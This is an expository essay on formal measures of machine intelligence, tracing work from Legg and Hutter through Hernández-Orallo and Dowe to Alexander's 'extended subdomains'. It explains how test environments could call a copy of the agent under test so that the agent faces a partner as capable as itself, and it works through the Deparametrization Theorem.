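# Alexander's "Extended Subdomains": testing an AI's social intelligence with copies of itself

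## The problem: simple tests contain no intelligent partners

Researchers usually measure an artificial system's intelligence by giving it a set of tasks and adding up its scores. Social intelligence, the ability to do well when the outcome depends on other intelligent agents, is hard to measure this way because a task tests it only if another intelligent agent takes part. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, noticed that such agents are almost never present in tests that draw their tasks from the space of all computer programs and favour simple ones. Samuel Allen Alexander (2022), in *Extended subdomains*, argues that any benchmark made of simple tasks has this problem, and proposes to fix it by letting each task simulate the system under test, so that a copy of the system plays the partner or opponent.

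### Agents, environments and one score for all of them

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards. The agent, which is whatever the examiner wants to test, takes turns with a program called the environment. On each round the environment puts out a reward and an observation, and the agent replies with an action. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe illustrate this with a chimpanzee that has three buttons. On each round a ball appears at random in one of three cells. If the chimpanzee presses the button that matches the cell, it gets a banana (reward 1), and otherwise it gets nothing (reward 0). A chimpanzee that has worked out the rule earns a banana every round, and one that presses at random earns one in about a third of the rounds. The examiner doesn't have to explain the task, so the same set-up can test an ape, a person or a piece of software.

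A single environment of this kind measures very little. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that an intelligent agent does well in a wide range of environments. To make the range as wide as they can, they include every environment that a computer could simulate. Their one restriction is that the total reward in an environment can't exceed 1, since otherwise many agents would collect infinite reward and couldn't be compared. The chimpanzee's environment breaks this rule. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give a version that obeys it, in which the reward for a correct press halves each round (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). A robot that follows the ball then collects 1 in total, while a robot that always presses the first button gets 1/3 on average.

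To add up infinitely many such totals, Legg and Hutter need weights, and they take them from Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin tosses almost always has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string will do the job. Environments are programs too, so each of them has a K. Write π for the agent, μ for an environment and V(π, μ) for the total reward that π can expect in μ. The universal intelligence of π is then

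Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments that respect the limit on rewards. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight. Legg and Hutter's reason is Occam's razor: an agent that prefers the simplest explanation of what it has seen is behaving intelligently, and a measure ought to reward it, on average, for doing so.

Weighting all environments equally does not work, because there are infinitely many of them and no uniform distribution exists over an infinite list. Cutting the list down to a finite one leads to a different problem, the "no free lunch" result. Bill Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) considers environments with finitely many states that never return to a state they have left. If all environments of the same size count equally, and rewards at each time step carry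 the same weights in all of them, then every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. In such a collection, an environment's past behaviour is no guide to its future, so a more intelligent agent has no advantage.

The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, or strictly of "reference machine", because K is the length of a program on that machine. Changing the machine changes the lengths by at most a constant number of bits, but Hibbard shows that the constant can be large enough to matter. For any environment, one can build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" computes that environment and every other useful program must begin with a long row of zeros. That environment then has weight 1/2, all the others together have as little weight as one likes, and "universal" intelligence is in effect half the agent's score at a single task. Legg and Hutter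 admit that the ranking of agents can shift with the machine. They suggest keeping to simple machines, but concede that nobody has found an elegant way to choose one.

### The anytime test

Nobody can run Legg and Hutter's sum as a test, because it has infinitely many terms, each interaction may go on for ever, and no program computes K. To make a test that an examiner could use, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe take a finite sample of environments and limit the time in each. They replace K with the number of bits in the environment's program plus the logarithm of the longest time the program needs to respond to any action within a fixed number of rounds. They let rewards run from −1 to 1 and keep only environments in which an agent acting at random would average zero and in which the agent's actions can always still make a difference. The test starts with environments of the lowest complexity and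 a time allowance of about a microsecond. After each environment, the allowance grows by half, and the complexity goes up if the agent's average reward was positive and down if it was negative, in proportion to the reward. The examiner may stop at any moment and read off the average so far, hence the name "anytime test".

They had another reason for letting the difficulty adapt. They estimate that under Legg and Hutter's weights, the roughly 16 environments of complexity 4 or less would carry about 95% of the total. The figure is rough and would change with the reference machine, but it fairly shows how heavily the weights favor simple environments. A four-bit program is too short to describe much of a game, let alone another player.

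### The missing company

Near the end of the 2010 paper, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe briefly ask whether a random selection of environments resembles the places where intelligent species actually succeed. They cite a 2007 study in comparative psychology, in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and chimpanzees had very similar skills in dealing with the physical world, but the children were well ahead of both ape species in dealing with the social world. If that is right, a test with no social side could miss what sets human intelligence apart.

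If intelligence is computable, some environments in Legg and Hutter's sum contain intelligent beings, and in a few of them the beings are present from the first round. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider these environments so complex that the chance of drawing one is almost zero, and they conclude that "we cannot bind the evaluation of social intelligence to this remote chance". Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for an environment containing a competent negotiator is 1,000 bits long. The environment's weight in the sum is then 2^−1000, or about one part in 10^301, so an agent could be hopeless at negotiating there with no detectable effect on its score.

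Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give an example of a simple environment in which an agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid with two objects, Good and Evil. The agent earns more the closer it is to Good and the farther it is from Evil. Each object repeats a fixed list of moves forever. In one of the simplest cases, Good always steps left and Evil always steps right, so an agent that bumps into Good and then keeps walking left will score close to the maximum. They describe the objects as simulated agents, "very naïve in this case", and it would be odd to credit a high-scoring agent with social skill.

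The adaptive difficulty does not help much either. A strong agent does reach levels where programs are long enough to contain an intelligent inhabitant, but at each level the test still picks environments without regard to what lives in them, and a long program is far more likely to be long for some other reason. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe themselves point out that high complexity does not make an environment difficult, since a complex environment may behave without any pattern for a thousand rounds and then repeat those rounds forever.

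They also observe that social environments are the normal case for agents produced by evolution, because every intelligent animal we know of descends from ancestors that competed and sometimes cooperated with other animals. A distribution over programs that almost never produces a social environment therefore poorly represents the world in which intelligence arose. They conclude that the examiner has to insert the other agents on purpose.

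### Alexander's general version

Alexander argues that the problem arises even without Legg and Hutter's formula. In Atari games, a familiar benchmark for game-playing programs, the enemies and allies are simple automatons. Making such a game truly social would require replacing them with intelligent agents, and any such agent would be far more complex than the game around it. Replacing an enemy's script with a random one would have a negligible chance of making the enemy intelligent.

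Alexander states the problem for any area of AI in which researchers score systems on "test-cases", which can be games, environments, sets of images or anything else a benchmark might contain. A test-case with genuine intelligence built in must be highly complex, so no fixed library of simple test-cases will include one, and no simple procedure for generating test-cases will produce one with more than negligible probability. Because social intelligence requires interaction with other genuine intelligences, neither method can measure it reliably.

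If a fixed library holds only simple things and intelligent opponents are not simple, then it holds no intelligent opponents. This argument does not carry over to generators, because a simple generator can produce complex things. A program that tosses coins is very short, yet nearly everything it prints is complex. However, it almost never prints any particular complex thing, or any member of a sufficiently rare class of them. So to show that a simple generator will miss the intelligent test-cases, we need them to be rare as well as complex. Alexander explicitly assumes that they are rare. Of all programs of a given length n, the share that are artificial general intelligences (systems with broad, human-like competence) is presumably close to zero. One could get around this assumption by designing a programming language in which a known intelligent program has a one-character name, much as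 Hibbard's machine gives a chosen environment a one-bit program. Alexander rules this out by limiting the assumption to natural programming languages, whose meaning does not depend on any intelligent program already known.

Alexander's assumption is plausible, but it applies to picking a program at random, with every program of a given length equally likely. A simple procedure could favor some programs over others. For example, a procedure that bred programs, had them compete and kept the winners would also have a short description, and the assumption does not rule it out.

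Alexander uses an example from image classification to show how far the problem reaches. Suppose an intelligent classifier, A₀, has learnt from examples to label images 0 or 1. We can test another classifier, A, by measuring how well it learns to distinguish the images A₀ labels 0 from those it labels 1. This test-case is complex because it contains A₀, so no simple library or generator would include it. Alexander suggests that it could count as a test of social intelligence, since A has to anticipate a colleague. It fits the definition, because A's success depends on what another intelligent agent does. But the interaction is limited, because A₀ never reacts to A and, from A's side, is just a complicated rule for sorting images.

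### Does intelligence need a long program?

The argument so far assumes that an intelligent partner makes a test-case complex. If "complex" means a high K, this is much less obvious than it looks, because K measures the length of a program and ignores how long the program runs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe remark that the rules of Go are very simple. The instruction to search every line of play to the end of the game is simple too. Together they give a perfect opponent with a tiny K, though it would take impractically long to choose its first move.

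Search generalises beyond a single game, even if exhaustive search in one game is not genuine intelligence. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent, AIXItl, that runs all programs up to some length l and time limit t per round and uses a fixed criterion to select the best. If any program within those limits outperforms human beings, AIXItl will too, and it will take longer only by a constant factor (an "unfortunately very large" one). Its own code consists of the search, the selection rule and the numbers l and t, none of which needs much space.

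A short program might also produce intelligent agents through evolution. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay about predictors that weight hypotheses the way Legg and Hutter weight environments, points out that a universe with regular laws takes very few bits to specify. For example, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, has only a few lines of rules but produces very rich behaviour. The essay adds that agents with preferences quite likely appear somewhere in such a universe, which is a reasonable conjecture. A test would need additional bits, though, because its program must also find those agents and connect them to the examinee. If they occupy one spot among 10^100 places and moments, specifying that spot directly takes about 330 bits, and a weight of 2^−330 is negligible. There might be a shorter way to find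 them, but nobody knows, so the claim that environments with intelligent agents must have a high K remains unproved.

Brute force no longer helps if complexity includes running time. Legg and Hutter themselves suggest that a workable test should count running time, because we would not usually call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) similarly proposes including an environment's expected running time in its complexity. If complexity is length plus the logarithm (to base 2) of time, a program that takes T steps to respond has its weight divided by T. AIXItl must run about 2^l programs, so its running time adds at least l bits to its complexity, which is as many as writing out the intelligent program in full would add.

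If an intelligent program takes many thousands of bits to write out, evolving one could in theory take fewer. A run of 10^40 steps, for example, adds only about 133 bits. But such a run would take too long, because Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want environments that respond at once, and they find it unacceptable for an agent to wait even several hours for its next observation.

A theorem by Legg appears at first to settle the question in Alexander's favour. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. The proof builds, for any predictor, a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's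 guess. The predictor is always wrong, but the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each guess. So every simple predictor fails to learn some simple sequence. Legg extends the result to reinforcement learners, which have to predict their rewards, and to measures of complexity that include running time.

A lemma in the same paper points the other way. It shows that one short predictor, of fixed size, learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can compute in fewer than 2^n steps (for all n beyond some point). Before guessing symbol n+1, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, discards those that disagree with what it has seen, and follows the first that remains. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute therefore require a long predictor, and no examiner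 will ever set them. A short program is enough for anything that could occur in a real test if computing time is unlimited, but by its fiftieth guess this predictor needs up to about 5 × 10^30 steps.

Legg's results therefore do not show that a useful partner needs a long program. They leave open whether such a partner's program could be both short and fast, as a test of the 2010 kind would require. Even if such programs exist, Alexander's assumption about rarity implies that a random draw will almost never produce one, and breeding them takes longer than the test allows. An examiner who wants a test-case to contain an intelligent partner that responds promptly will have to find another source.

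## The first answer: put other agents into the test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue for deliberately putting other agents into the test on the grounds that intelligence has always evolved among other living things. For a creature with such a history, they write, "a social environment should not only be probable but even necessary", and much of the complexity it faces comes from the animals and plants around it.

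The argument is about how natural intelligence arose. An engineered agent needn't have arisen that way, and it could be intelligent without ever having met another agent. The argument does support the weaker claim that a test without other agents leaves out much of what intelligence has been used for so far, which is enough to justify adding some.

They first suggest that the examiner test many agents alone, including the one of interest, and then put agents of similar intelligence together in environments where they have to compete or collaborate. But the examiner learns little about social skill from the solo round. Judging by Herrmann's study, a solo round about physical things would match a child with a chimpanzee.

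### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

A year later Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, put the evolutionary argument into mathematical form. They objected that testing agents on randomly drawn programs might be "like evaluating or defining intelligent agents for Mars". Imitating the places where human adults or small children live would tie the test to one species and make it useless for agents far beyond human intelligence. They wanted a formal method for filling environments with capable agents without modelling them on people, and named it after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace.

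In this recipe all agents have the same "body": they can take the same actions and receive the same kinds of observation, and the environment treats them all alike. The process starts with a random environment μ and m random agents, and simpler programs are more likely in both cases. The probability of a particular starting combination is

p₀(μ, π₁, …, πₘ) = 2^(−K(μ)) · 2^(−K(π₁)) · … · 2^(−K(πₘ)).

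The agents then begin to act and collect rewards between −1 and 1. After each step an agent may die, with a probability that depends on its average reward R so far:

d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε,

where δ and ε are small constants. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, for example, an agent that averages 1 has a 1% chance of dying at each step, an agent that averages 0 has a 6% chance, and an agent that averages −1 has an 11% chance. New agents replace the dead. There is also a small chance at each step that a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay, so an agent can't survive for long by specialising in one place.

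Write qᵢ for the probability of finding a given agent in the population after i steps. The Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree i is then

pᵢ(μ, π₁, …, πₘ) = 2^(−K(μ)) · qᵢ(π₁) · … · qᵢ(πₘ).

The environments stay as simple as before, and only the other agents in them change. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare a low degree to the Precambrian Earth, where a mammal was far less likely than it is today. They leave out mutation, inheritance and the rest of biology because they want to select individuals that adapt well to one another.

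They call the distribution uncomputable because it uses K, which is uncomputable, for the environment and for every agent. Computable substitutes for K exist, but they would make the calculation too slow to be practical. The definition also leaves choices open, including the number of agents, the number of steps, the death rate and the reference machines, so it describes infinitely many distributions.

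How strongly it favours intelligence depends on where new agents come from, and the paper allows two sources. Suppose an intelligent agent needs a 1,000-bit program and always earns 1, while the others average 0. If new agents come from the original distribution, then at the death rates above, the intelligent agent lives about six times as long as the others, and its share of the population settles at about 6 × 2^−1000, which is still negligible. If new agents come from the current distribution qᵢ, successful agents are in effect copied. The intelligent agent's share then grows by about 5% per step while it is rare, so it takes about 14,000 steps to make up for the factor of 2^1000. This works only in theory, because a simulation with a million agents would almost certainly never contain an intelligent agent to copy.

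### Certification by levels

For actual testing, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues replace natural selection with artificial selection. The examiner puts a first generation of agents of unknown intelligence into a shared environment and lets them interact until each has a reliable average reward. The examiner then removes mostly the worst agents and adds some newcomers. Agents certified at one level populate the tests for the next. After many rounds in a variety of environments, only socially intelligent agents should score well.

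They concede that this resembles putting humans inside the test, as the Turing test does. But their procedure doesn't rely on human language and works with any kind of agent. It could also continue past human intelligence, since each level draws its partners from the best agents of the previous level. The examiner can also choose which social skill to test. If a reward disappears when one agent takes it, the agents have to compete, and if it remains for the others, they have a reason to cooperate.

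A highly intelligent agent might score worse than a less intelligent one at a low level, for instance because it expects subtle opponents and misreads clumsy ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would let such an agent try again at a higher level, in case it belongs there. Failing a low level therefore doesn't prove an agent unfit for a higher one, so the levels are a looser scale than the word "certified" suggests. The paper proposes this procedure but doesn't test it.

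### Humans against a simple learning program

The same group tried a version of the test without other intelligent agents. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave it to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Each test had seven environments with three to nine connected cells. Good and Evil again repeated a fixed list of moves, but Good now left positive rewards behind it and Evil left negative ones. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and had to work out which symbol brought rewards. They had 20 moves in the smallest environment, 80 in the largest and 350 in total. Q-learning did the same exercises.

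Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, where random moves would average 0. A gap this size could easily arise by chance (P = 0.506). Both scored lower on more complex patterns, so the test was measuring something, but it did not distinguish university staff from an algorithm that the experimenters "do not consider very intelligent".

They mainly suspect the choice of environments. They argue that drawing from the universal distribution "makes any kind of rich interaction impossible", even when the environment is complex. A better distribution, in their view, would give more weight to social abilities, to environments that react and to knowledge that builds up from one task to the next. Missing social content is therefore only part of their diagnosis, and the experiment couldn't isolate it. They also mention the small sample and their many simplifications. In addition, they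 had chosen Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations on similar environments, an advantage no human participant had.

The participants' own comments suggest a more ordinary explanation. Insa Cabrera's master's thesis on the same experiment, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), reports that most of them didn't understand how the exercises worked until halfway through. By then the patterns were getting hard to memorise, and the coloured cells had distracted many participants. Neither side came near the best achievable score. In one eight-cell environment, an agent that could see Good's and Evil's next moves averaged about 0.83, while Q-learning reached about 0.625 only after thousands of moves. Perhaps 350 moves were too few to tell a good learner from a poor one.

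The thesis also describes an attempt to make the environments "social". Insa Cabrera put Q-learning into the same space as three other programs: one that moved at random, one that followed Good around and one that could see the next moves. The follower and the one that could see ahead did as well as before, but Q-learning did worse, because its table has to list every arrangement of the agents it can see. With nine cells, adding three agents raises the maximum number of arrangements from 729 (9³) to 531,441 (9⁶), and the run lasted only 10,000 moves. The added agents had no effect on anyone's rewards, because two agents in the same cell both received the full amount. An agent that ignored the others lost nothing, so it is hard to call this a test of social intelligence.

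### What makes a test social

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, try to say what else it needs. They define social intelligence by results: an agent has it if it performs well among others, however friendly or unfriendly it may be. An environment now has several "slots", one for each participant. The examiner puts the tested agent π into one slot and a line-up l of other agents into the rest. If Rᵢ is the average reward that π can expect in slot i, its social intelligence is

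Υ(π) = Σ_μ w(μ) Σᵢ w(i, μ) Σ_l w(l) · Rᵢ(μ, l, π).

The sums run over environments, slots and line-ups, and each w is a weight that the examiner chooses. For example, to test the members of a chess club, the examiner could use chess as the only environment, have them always play white, and weight the ten best players in Spain equally as opponents. Legg and Hutter's formula needed weights only for environments, but here the examiner must also decide how much each possible partner counts before an agent can have a social intelligence score.

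The formula would still allow environments where nothing social happens, so Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo add properties that a good test should have. In one example, two agents in separate mazes each receive the average of both rewards. Each agent's reward then depends on the other, but neither can see or influence what the other does. To rule this out, they measure how much an agent's actions change when its partners change ("action dependency"), as well as how much its rewards change ("reward dependency"). They also ask whether an agent gains by anticipating the others, whether the test gives different agents different scores, and whether it can rank them consistently. Some of these properties apply to any psychological test, which should measure the intended ability and little else, reliably and in reasonable time.

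They apply the list to five games, the simplest of which is matching pennies. Two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and each can see the other's previous choice. The game is quick because every move is scored immediately, and it rewards anticipation. A player who always predicts the other correctly averages 1 point per round, while one who faces a random opponent averages 0. But the game doesn't allow cooperation, and it is so narrow that a program built only to play it might beat people without being socially intelligent.

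The analysis also shows how much the test depends on the partners. If all opponents behave identically, the tested agent has no reason to adapt to them, and action dependency falls to zero. Against a player who tosses a fair coin, every strategy averages 0, so the score can't distinguish intelligent agents from unintelligent ones. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo say that a bad selection of partners is "disastrous" for action and reward dependency in all five games. They find that none of the five is a valid test on its own. The prisoner's dilemma is also too narrow, robot football requires understanding how a ball moves, and Pac-Man and a pursuit game stop being informative when the players are very intelligent.

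### Where the partners come from

Alexander objects that the examiner has no easy way to get intelligent agents for the test. Agents generated at random will almost never be intelligent, just as random test-cases almost never contain intelligence. Finding a method that does generate intelligent agents is nearly as hard as building artificial general intelligence, so we would have to solve most of the problem before we could measure progress on it.

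The objection is right about random partners, and matching pennies shows how little a test with them can measure. Certification by levels avoids the objection at the bottom of the scale, because the procedure can start from weak agents, which are easy to write. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo recommend starting with partners who are "not too smart", since the examiner doesn't yet know how good the tested agent is, and switching to stronger ones as its level becomes clearer. But selection only sorts the agents that somebody has supplied. If the best of them is mediocre, the top level is mediocre too, and Alexander's objection applies again if the examiner counts on random newcomers to improve on it.

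This was a serious practical obstacle in 2022, but it is a much smaller one now that anyone can pay to use capable general-purpose models. An examiner can give one model the role of a rival and another the role of a colleague without knowing how to build either. These partners are not simple programs, so Alexander is still right that no library of simple test-cases will contain them. But an examiner who only wants a useful test has no reason to require them to be simple.

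The examiner still has to choose the partners, and that choice can decide which agent scores highest. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each decide whether to stay silent or blame the other. On Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's scale, both get 0.33 if both stay silent and −0.33 if both blame. If only one blames, that one gets 1 and the other gets −1. Suppose one agent always blames, while another starts by staying silent and then copies its partner's previous move. Some of their partners always stay silent, and the rest are copiers too. Over many rounds, the copier averages 0.33 with every partner, while the blamer averages 1 with the silent partners and close to −0.33 with the copiers. The blamer therefore scores about 0.47 and wins if 60% of the partners always stay silent, but scores about 0.2 and loses if only 40% do. The ranking reverses when half of the partners always stay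 silent.

The definition doesn't specify which mixture of partners is correct. An examiner could choose partners like those the agent will meet in use, which is sensible for a particular job but doesn't give a universal measure. Using many different partners also helps, but models trained on similar data may share habits, so ten models can amount to fewer than ten different partners. The scores also go out of date as companies replace their models, unless the examiner can keep the old ones running.

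The supply problem remains for an agent that is more capable than any other. An examiner can find plenty of weaker partners for it and learn how well it helps, persuades or exploits them. But the examiner can't learn how it would deal with an equal, because no separately built agent is as capable.

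## Alexander's answer: let the test simulate the agent

A copy of the agent under test is always a partner exactly as capable as the agent. Alexander proposes that the test-case run such a copy. The test-case can still be short, because it contains only the rules of the game and an instruction to get the copy's next move.

Alexander, of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, presented the idea at AGI-22, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Seattle from 19 to 22 August 2022. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the paper among the full oral presentations on its conference page, *15th AGI 2022*. Springer published it in 2023 in volume 13539 of Lecture Notes in Computer Science, on pages 147–157. Alexander thanks Hernández-Orallo for feedback in the acknowledgments.

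### How a test-case consults the agent

The test-case queries the copy of the agent through an oracle, which a program can call for answers. Given any history of observations, rewards and actions, the oracle returns the action that the agent would take next, even if the agent never experienced that history.

In matching pennies, the agent is the first player and wins when the choices match. The test-case keeps two records of the game, one from each player's point of view. In every round it passes the second player's record to the oracle and uses the answer as the opponent's choice. If both players start with the same observation and the agent makes no random choices, the copy's first choice is the same as the agent's, so the agent wins a point and the copy loses one. Their records then differ, and the two may start to play differently.

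Letting the agent play one side, then rewinding the game and letting it play the other, is not equivalent to using a copy. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) explain in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent remembers the first run, and that this memory may change what it does in the second. Running a copy does not affect the agent's own memory.

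Developers have long trained programs against copies of themselves in games from backgammon to StarCraft II, and Alexander does not claim to have invented the practice. The new suggestion is to use copies to measure social intelligence in general, across many tasks.

### The definitions

Alexander uses the word "subdomain" for an area of AI together with its tests. Formally, a subdomain is a list of five things, D = (A, U_A, T, U_T, L):

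- A is a set of programs, the AIs.
- U_A is the programming language of the AIs.
- T is a set of programs, the test-cases.
- U_T is the programming language of the test-cases. It includes all of U_A, and it may also have oracles.
- L is a computable scoring rule. For an AI a, a test-case t and a step n, L(a, t, n) is a rational number that measures how well a does on t at that step.

A must also contain every program in U_A that computes the same function as a program already in A, and the same must hold for T and U_T. In reinforcement learning, for example, A is the set of agents, T is the set of environments and L(a, t, n) is the nth reward that a receives in t.

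A subdomain is "code-independent" if scores depend only on what the programs compute. That is, if a₁ and a₂ compute the same function, and t₁ and t₂ compute the same function, then L(a₁, t₁, n) = L(a₂, t₂, n) for every n. The reinforcement-learning example meets this condition. The test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe recommend does not, because it limits the agent's time, and they expect a slower version of the same agent to score lower. They also give an untimed test, which counts rounds instead and should score both versions of the agent equally.

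To extend a subdomain, Alexander adds one new symbol to the language of the test-cases. Write □ for this symbol, and t[a] for the program that results from putting the AI a in place of every □ in t. An extended test-case is a program t for which t[a] belongs to T whichever AI we put in. Its scoring rule is

L′(a, t, n) = L(a, t[a], n).

The examiner fills the blank with the AI under test, then scores that AI on the resulting ordinary test-case. The extended subdomain D′ has the same AIs as D, in the same language.

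Because that language does not contain □, the test can call the AI but the AI cannot call the test. This prevents a problem in "program games", where each player submits a program that can read the others. If two such programs both begin by simulating each other, neither ever finishes. Alexander's test-cases do not need the remedy discussed in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), which gives each program a small chance of acting without simulating anyone, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends.

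A short lemma shows that D′ is a subdomain. Replacing a symbol with a piece of text is a mechanical operation, so L′ is computable because L is. Since t[a] always belongs to T, L always has a score for it. Alexander calls the lemma trivial but thinks its implications are profound, because an AI built only for the original tests can also take the extended ones. For example, a program that plays Atari games needs no modification to play an Atari game that secretly simulates that program.

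### The Deparametrization Theorem

Suppose an examiner has a procedure F that turns any AI into an ordinary test-case. F(a) might be a game with a built in as the player's partner. Alexander's theorem is that if D is code-independent, then there is a single extended test-case F*, about as complex as F, such that

L′(a, F*, n) = L(a, F(a), n)

for every AI a and every step n. The program F* has two lines:

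1. Take an input X.
2. Run the test-case F(□) on X and output the result.

The proof goes as follows.

1. F* consists of F and a few fixed instructions, so it is only slightly more complex than F.
2. Choose any AI a and put it in the blank. The resulting program, F*[a], takes X, runs F(a) on X and outputs the result.
3. F*[a] and F(a) therefore give the same output for every input, which means that they compute the same function.
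4. F(a) belongs to T by assumption. Since T contains every program that computes the same function as one of its members, F*[a] belongs to T as well.
5. This is true for every choice of a, so F* is an extended test-case.
6. By the definition of L′, the score L′(a, F*, n) equals L(a, F*[a], n).
7. Since D is code-independent, L(a, F*[a], n) equals L(a, F(a), n).

The proof is correct, and it is short because the definition of L′ already contains most of the argument. Alexander calls the theorem "clearly not a perfect solution" but says it "at least partly solves" the problem that simple tests contain no intelligent partners.

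One reason it is only partial is that the same a appears in the equation as both the examinee and the input to F. The scores could be arranged in a table with a row for every AI under test and a column for every possible partner. A test with a fixed partner gives one column of this table, while F* gives only the diagonal, where each AI meets itself. F* therefore contains no information about how an agent does with anyone else, although Alexander writes that it replaces the whole infinite family of tests F(a).

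### Super Breakout with a partner

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In Alexander's example, F(a) is the game Super Breakout with a as the player's partner, and F* is the same game with a clone of the player as partner. The paper gives no program lengths, so the numbers in this table are invented. They assume 20,000 bits for the game and 200 bits for the lines that hand control to a copy. The smaller partner is a one-megabyte program and the larger is a one-gigabyte program.

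| Program | Length with the smaller partner (bits) | Length with the larger partner (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Game with the partner built in | 8,020,000 | 8,000,020,000 |
| Game that calls a copy | 20,200 | 20,200 |
| Game that calls a copy, with the blank filled | 8,020,200 | 8,000,020,200 |

The game that calls a copy has the same length however large the agent is, but once the examiner fills in the blank, the program is as long as ever. The partner's complexity now comes from the agent. It is reasonable not to count that complexity as part of the test, since the agent has to exist before anyone can test it.

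The table leaves out running time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's measure of complexity counts it, so a copy that needs a trillion steps per move adds about 40 bits. That is a small amount, but it makes the complexity of the same test-case vary from agent to agent. A copy also takes as long as the original to choose a move, so a slow agent would have to wait for its copy, but the 2010 test requires environments to respond at once.

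### Tests that read the agent's code

Alexander introduces the oracle as something that gives the test-case the outputs the AI would produce, but the proof also relies on F having the AI's full program text. F takes an AI as input, and AIs are programs, so F can examine the program as well as run it.

Suppose F counts the characters in the AI's program. If the number is even, F(a) is an environment that gives a reward of 1 every round, and if it is odd, F(a) gives a reward of 0 every round. Both are ordinary environments, so the theorem applies. But adding one blank space to an agent's code switches its score on F* between 1 and 0 without changing its behaviour. The extension of a code-independent subdomain therefore need not be code-independent.

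As a result, we can't simply apply the theorem again to D′, because the theorem assumes code-independence. A weaker assumption would be enough, since the last step of the proof compares two test-cases run with the same AI program and so only requires that rewriting the *test-case* not change the score. D′ inherits this property from D. If two extended test-cases do the same thing whichever AI fills the blank, then filling both blanks with the AI *a* gives two ordinary test-cases that do the same thing.

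A bigger concern is that a score that depends on blank spaces does not measure intelligence. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar weakness in program games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. Two players who submit it will cooperate, but if one uses a slightly different version, both programs defect. Programs that simulate their opponents are more robust because they respond the same way to any two opponents that act the same. They can also deal with a large neural network, even though it may be impossible to prove anything useful about it.

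The corresponding rule for Alexander's tests would let a test-case send histories to the AI and receive actions, but not see the AI's code. Under this rule, if D is code-independent, D′ would be too. This access is enough for Super Breakout with a clone. Alexander and colleagues' 2021 paper uses a slightly different rule, in which the environment receives the agent's program but must respond in the same way to all programs that implement the same agent.

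An older theorem, due to Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield and to Ceitin, shows that the two rules are closely related. *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) explains that the theorem concerns functions that give an output for every input. If a machine has to decide whether such a function has some property, having a program for the function is no more useful than being able to run it. So if the tests must work for every agent that always replies, forbidding them to read code excludes, in principle, only procedures F whose results depend on how the code is written. In practice the loss could be larger, because the theorem doesn't limit how many times the machine may have to run the program.

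Some of the excluded tests are interesting. For example, Alexander and colleagues describe an environment that looks up an agent's learning rate, a setting that controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent. The environment then creates a variant of the agent with half that rate. It gives the agent a reward of 1 for acting as the variant would and −1 otherwise, so the agent has a reason to learn about its own workings. A test with access only to the agent's behaviour could not find or change the learning rate.

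But a programmer could easily defeat this test by writing the true learning rate into the agent's formulas and leaving a dummy setting for the environment to halve. The agent would behave as before in every situation and its "variant" would be identical to it, so the agent would earn 1 every round without knowing anything about itself. There seems little reason to accept this risk in a test of social intelligence, where a copy only has to play a part.

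### How much a short test counts

Alexander estimates that a simple game against a copy takes 10 or 20 lines of code, which is very short for a test with an intelligent opponent but still long by the standards of Legg and Hutter's sum. If the 20 lines compress to 500 bits, a generous assumption, the test's weight is 2^−500, or about 3 in 10^151. A thousand such tests would together weigh about 3 in 10^148. With the invented lengths above, calling a copy instead of building in the smaller partner raises Super Breakout's weight from about 1 in 10^2,414,261 to about 1 in 10^6,081, which is still too small to noticeably change any agent's score.

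One could leave out the non-social environments and share the weight among the rest. Alexander and colleagues already measure self-reflection with a sum over all extended environments, and Alexander suggests that restricting the sum to social ones could give a formal measure of social intelligence. But Alexander admits to not knowing how to pick out the social environments.

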